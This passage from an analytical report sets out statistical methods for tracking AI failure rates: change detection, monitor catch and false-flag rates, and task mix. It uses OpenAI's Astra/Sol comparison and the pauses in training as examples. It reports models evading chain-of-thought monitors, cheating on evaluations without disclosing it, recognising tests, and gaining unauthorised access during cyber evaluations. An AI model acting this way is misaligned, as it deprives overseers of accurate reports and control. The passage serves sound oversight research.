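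*Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) reduces this lag by computing one confidence sequence forwards from the start of the data and another backwards from the present. It reports a change when the two do not overlap. The backward sequence depends mostly on recent data, so a long good record does not hide a rise in the failure rate. When the method is applied to harmful shifts, the expected delay is shorter for larger increases in average error.

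All of these monitors need someone to establish which answers were wrong, which is often the main expense. The prediction-powered approach combines many cheap automatic judgements with a few reliable ones. Suppose an automatic grader marks 4% of 10,000 answers as wrong. People check a random 500 of them and find 5% wrong, where the grader had marked only 3%. The grader's figure was 2 percentage points too low in the sample, so the estimate for all the answers is 4% + 2% = 6%. This works well for common errors, but Astra's rate of severe flags is 0.063%, and at that rate a random sample of 500 tasks would contain a severe case less than a third of the time.

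*WATCH* (2025) deals with changes in what people ask. It builds on conformal test martingales, which rank each new observation by how unusual it is compared with earlier ones. As in Saha and Ramdas's 2026 ranking method, ranks that are not random count as evidence of a change. *WATCH* adds weights to adjust for mild changes in the inputs. If long questions become twice as common, it gives them twice the weight, so the increase alone does not set off an alarm. As with Podkopaev and Ramdas's method, the operator can stop at any time and the limit on false alarms still holds.

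Frequent releases weaken the limit on false alarms. If the operator restarts a monitor at each of ten releases, and each monitor has a 5% chance of ever giving a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm across the ten is up to 40%. Dividing the 5% among the releases restores the overall guarantee but makes each monitor slower to raise an alarm.

### Changes in the monitor

If failures occur at a rate λ and the monitor catches a fraction c of them, the recorded rate is cλ. If a better monitor raises c from 50% to 80%, the recorded rate rises by a factor of 1.6 even though the model's behavior hasn't changed. A CUSUM tuned to a rise of this size, with a threshold of ln(1000), would raise an alarm after about 73 recorded failures.

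In 2026, OpenAI increased the number of misbehaviour categories it tracks from 6 to 11 and, with Astra's release, extended its monitoring to all external use of the model with tools. Both changes would increase the number of recorded incidents even if behaviour stayed the same, so a comparison of flags before and after September would reflect the changes in monitoring as well as any change in the model's behaviour.

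If the catch rate c is known, multiplying the exposure t by c gives the exposure that the monitor effectively covered. The second parameter of the gamma posterior then becomes β + ct instead of β + t. Fifty recorded failures in 100,000 tasks at a 50% catch rate and 80 at an 80% catch rate both give a corrected rate of 100 failures per 100,000 tasks. The correction matters just as much when no failures are recorded. At a 50% catch rate, the 95% upper bound after 100,000 tasks with no recorded failures is 6 per 100,000 instead of 3.

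An operator can estimate the catch rate by planting known failures and counting how many the monitor finds. Finding 40 of 50 gives a catch rate of 80%, with a 95% interval from 66% to 90%. The corrected figure of 100 per 100,000 could therefore be from 89 to 121, and this range doesn't include chance variation in the 80 recorded failures. The planted failures have to be as hard to find as real ones.

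False flags need a second correction. If the monitor wrongly flags a fraction f of the harmless tasks, the recorded share of flagged tasks is r = cλ + f(1 − λ), which gives

λ = (r − f)/(c − f)

When failures are rare, the monitor's false-flag rate f can affect the recorded failure rate more than its catch rate c. Suppose that 0.05% of tasks contain a real failure, the monitor catches 80% of them, and f is 0.1%. The monitor then flags 0.14% of tasks, and most of the flags are false. If a more cautious setting doubles f, the recorded rate rises by 71% even though the model hasn't changed.

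The safest way to compare two versions is to run both on the same tasks with the same monitor, because c then cancels out of the ratio. OpenAI did this with 54,218 past tasks from its employees' use of Codex, its coding tool. The monitor raised 34 severe flags for Astra and 73 for Sol. Astra's rate was therefore 53% lower, with a 95% interval from 30% to 69% if the two counts are treated as independent. Because both rates are so low, detecting a return from Astra's rate to Sol's at a threshold of ln(1000) would take about 22,000 tasks and 30 flags.

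The catch rate cancels out of the comparison only if it is the same for both versions. OpenAI's monitor judged these tasks by reading the model's chain of thought, its written reasoning. OpenAI reports that Astra's chain of thought is less likely than earlier models' to reveal misbehaviour, and that Astra can sometimes evade monitors when told to. If the monitor caught 80% of Sol's severe failures but 37% of Astra's, the two models would have failed equally often. A gap that large would be surprising in ordinary coding work, but we can't rule it out from the flag counts.

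A model's own reports are also an unreliable way to track its failures. Every model that AISI tested for cheating in evaluations tried to cheat. The models did not reliably report it when asked, and their reasoning often did not mention it. A failure record built from such reports would mostly reflect how often a model discloses its failures.

### Changes in users and tasks

A change in the mix of tasks can change a model's overall failure rate, just as a change in the mix of driving situations can for a car. Suppose a model fails in 0.1% of routine coding tasks and 5% of difficult security tasks. If security tasks grow from 1% to 4% of its work, the overall rate doubles from 0.15% to 0.30%, although the rate for each type of task is unchanged. Recording failures by type of task and recalculating the total for a fixed mix corrects for this. With security tasks held at their original 1% share,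 the rate is still 0.15%.

OpenAI's comparison also kept the mix of tasks fixed by giving both models the same ones. It left the earlier conversation unchanged, had each model produce only the final turn, and used a language model to simulate the tools' responses. This makes the comparison fair to both models on past work, but it does not cover what people will ask of a stronger model. It also leaves out errors that build up over several turns.

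The models also sometimes noticed that the simulation might be a test. Astra's reasoning showed this awareness in 9.6% of the tasks and Sol's in 2.8%, compared with 0.76% in the original traffic. When OpenAI removed every task in which either model showed it, Astra still had about 57% fewer severe flags. This makes it less likely that Astra behaved better only because it had recognised a test, although a model can recognise one without saying so in its reasoning.

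Changes in reporting can also distort the record. Publicity about an incident can raise c without any change to the software by leading users to report more, as it may have done with Waymo's school-bus violations. Because the operator cannot plant failures among its users as easily as in its own logs, a better check is to compare user reports with a random sample of tasks that trained reviewers examine the same way every month.

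### What developers said when they resumed paused work

After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI paused research runs in which its most advanced models could execute code or use tools with internet access. OpenAI said in August that it had then examined each workload to decide whether it could safely resume. Some resumed under new controls, which included more monitoring and stronger isolation of test environments, while others needed further changes. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported on 18 August that smaller-scale training was continuing but the largest planned runs remained on hold.

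OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that OpenAI restarted its large training run on 28 August, after putting new safety and security requirements in place. The post gives failure rates for models in tests, but says that these do not describe normal use. In one result, Sol made attempts on the planted targets in 56% of its runs and Astra in none. The post gives no rate of unauthorised actions during training, either before the pause or after the restart. OpenAI therefore resumed training because it had met its requirements, not because it had measured a lower failure rate in the changed system.

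Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, described incidents in which the company's models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cyber evaluations. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported the next day that the company had paused parts of its work and had since resumed most of it "under new safeguards". That phrase describes controls, not a measured failure rate. In a later assessment, Anthropic said that its pre-release audits had not warned it of misbehaviour this severe. It has since added tests for that behaviour, including a misconfigured security task that cannot be solved within the permitted scope.

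Both companies had good reasons to rely on controls. Isolation can prevent harm even if the model's behaviour has not improved, and an engineer can check it directly. But a developer could also set a numerical condition for restarting, at least for behaviour that simulations can provoke. If the condition were an unrequested attack in fewer than 1% of runs, 300 runs without an attack would meet it with 95% confidence. If the monitor caught only 80% of attacks, 375 runs would be needed. Astra's 2 attacks in 500 runs under AISI's stricter wording would narrowly miss the condition, because the upper bound on its attack rate would be 1.3%.

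Such a result would apply only to the version tested. Training changes a model continuously, so its failure rate can drift during the run the test was meant to clear. The monitor's catch rate can drift too, since OpenAI found that Astra's ability to control its chain of thought increased during training. A developer would have to repeat the test at intervals during the run, with fresh planted failures each time to check the monitor.
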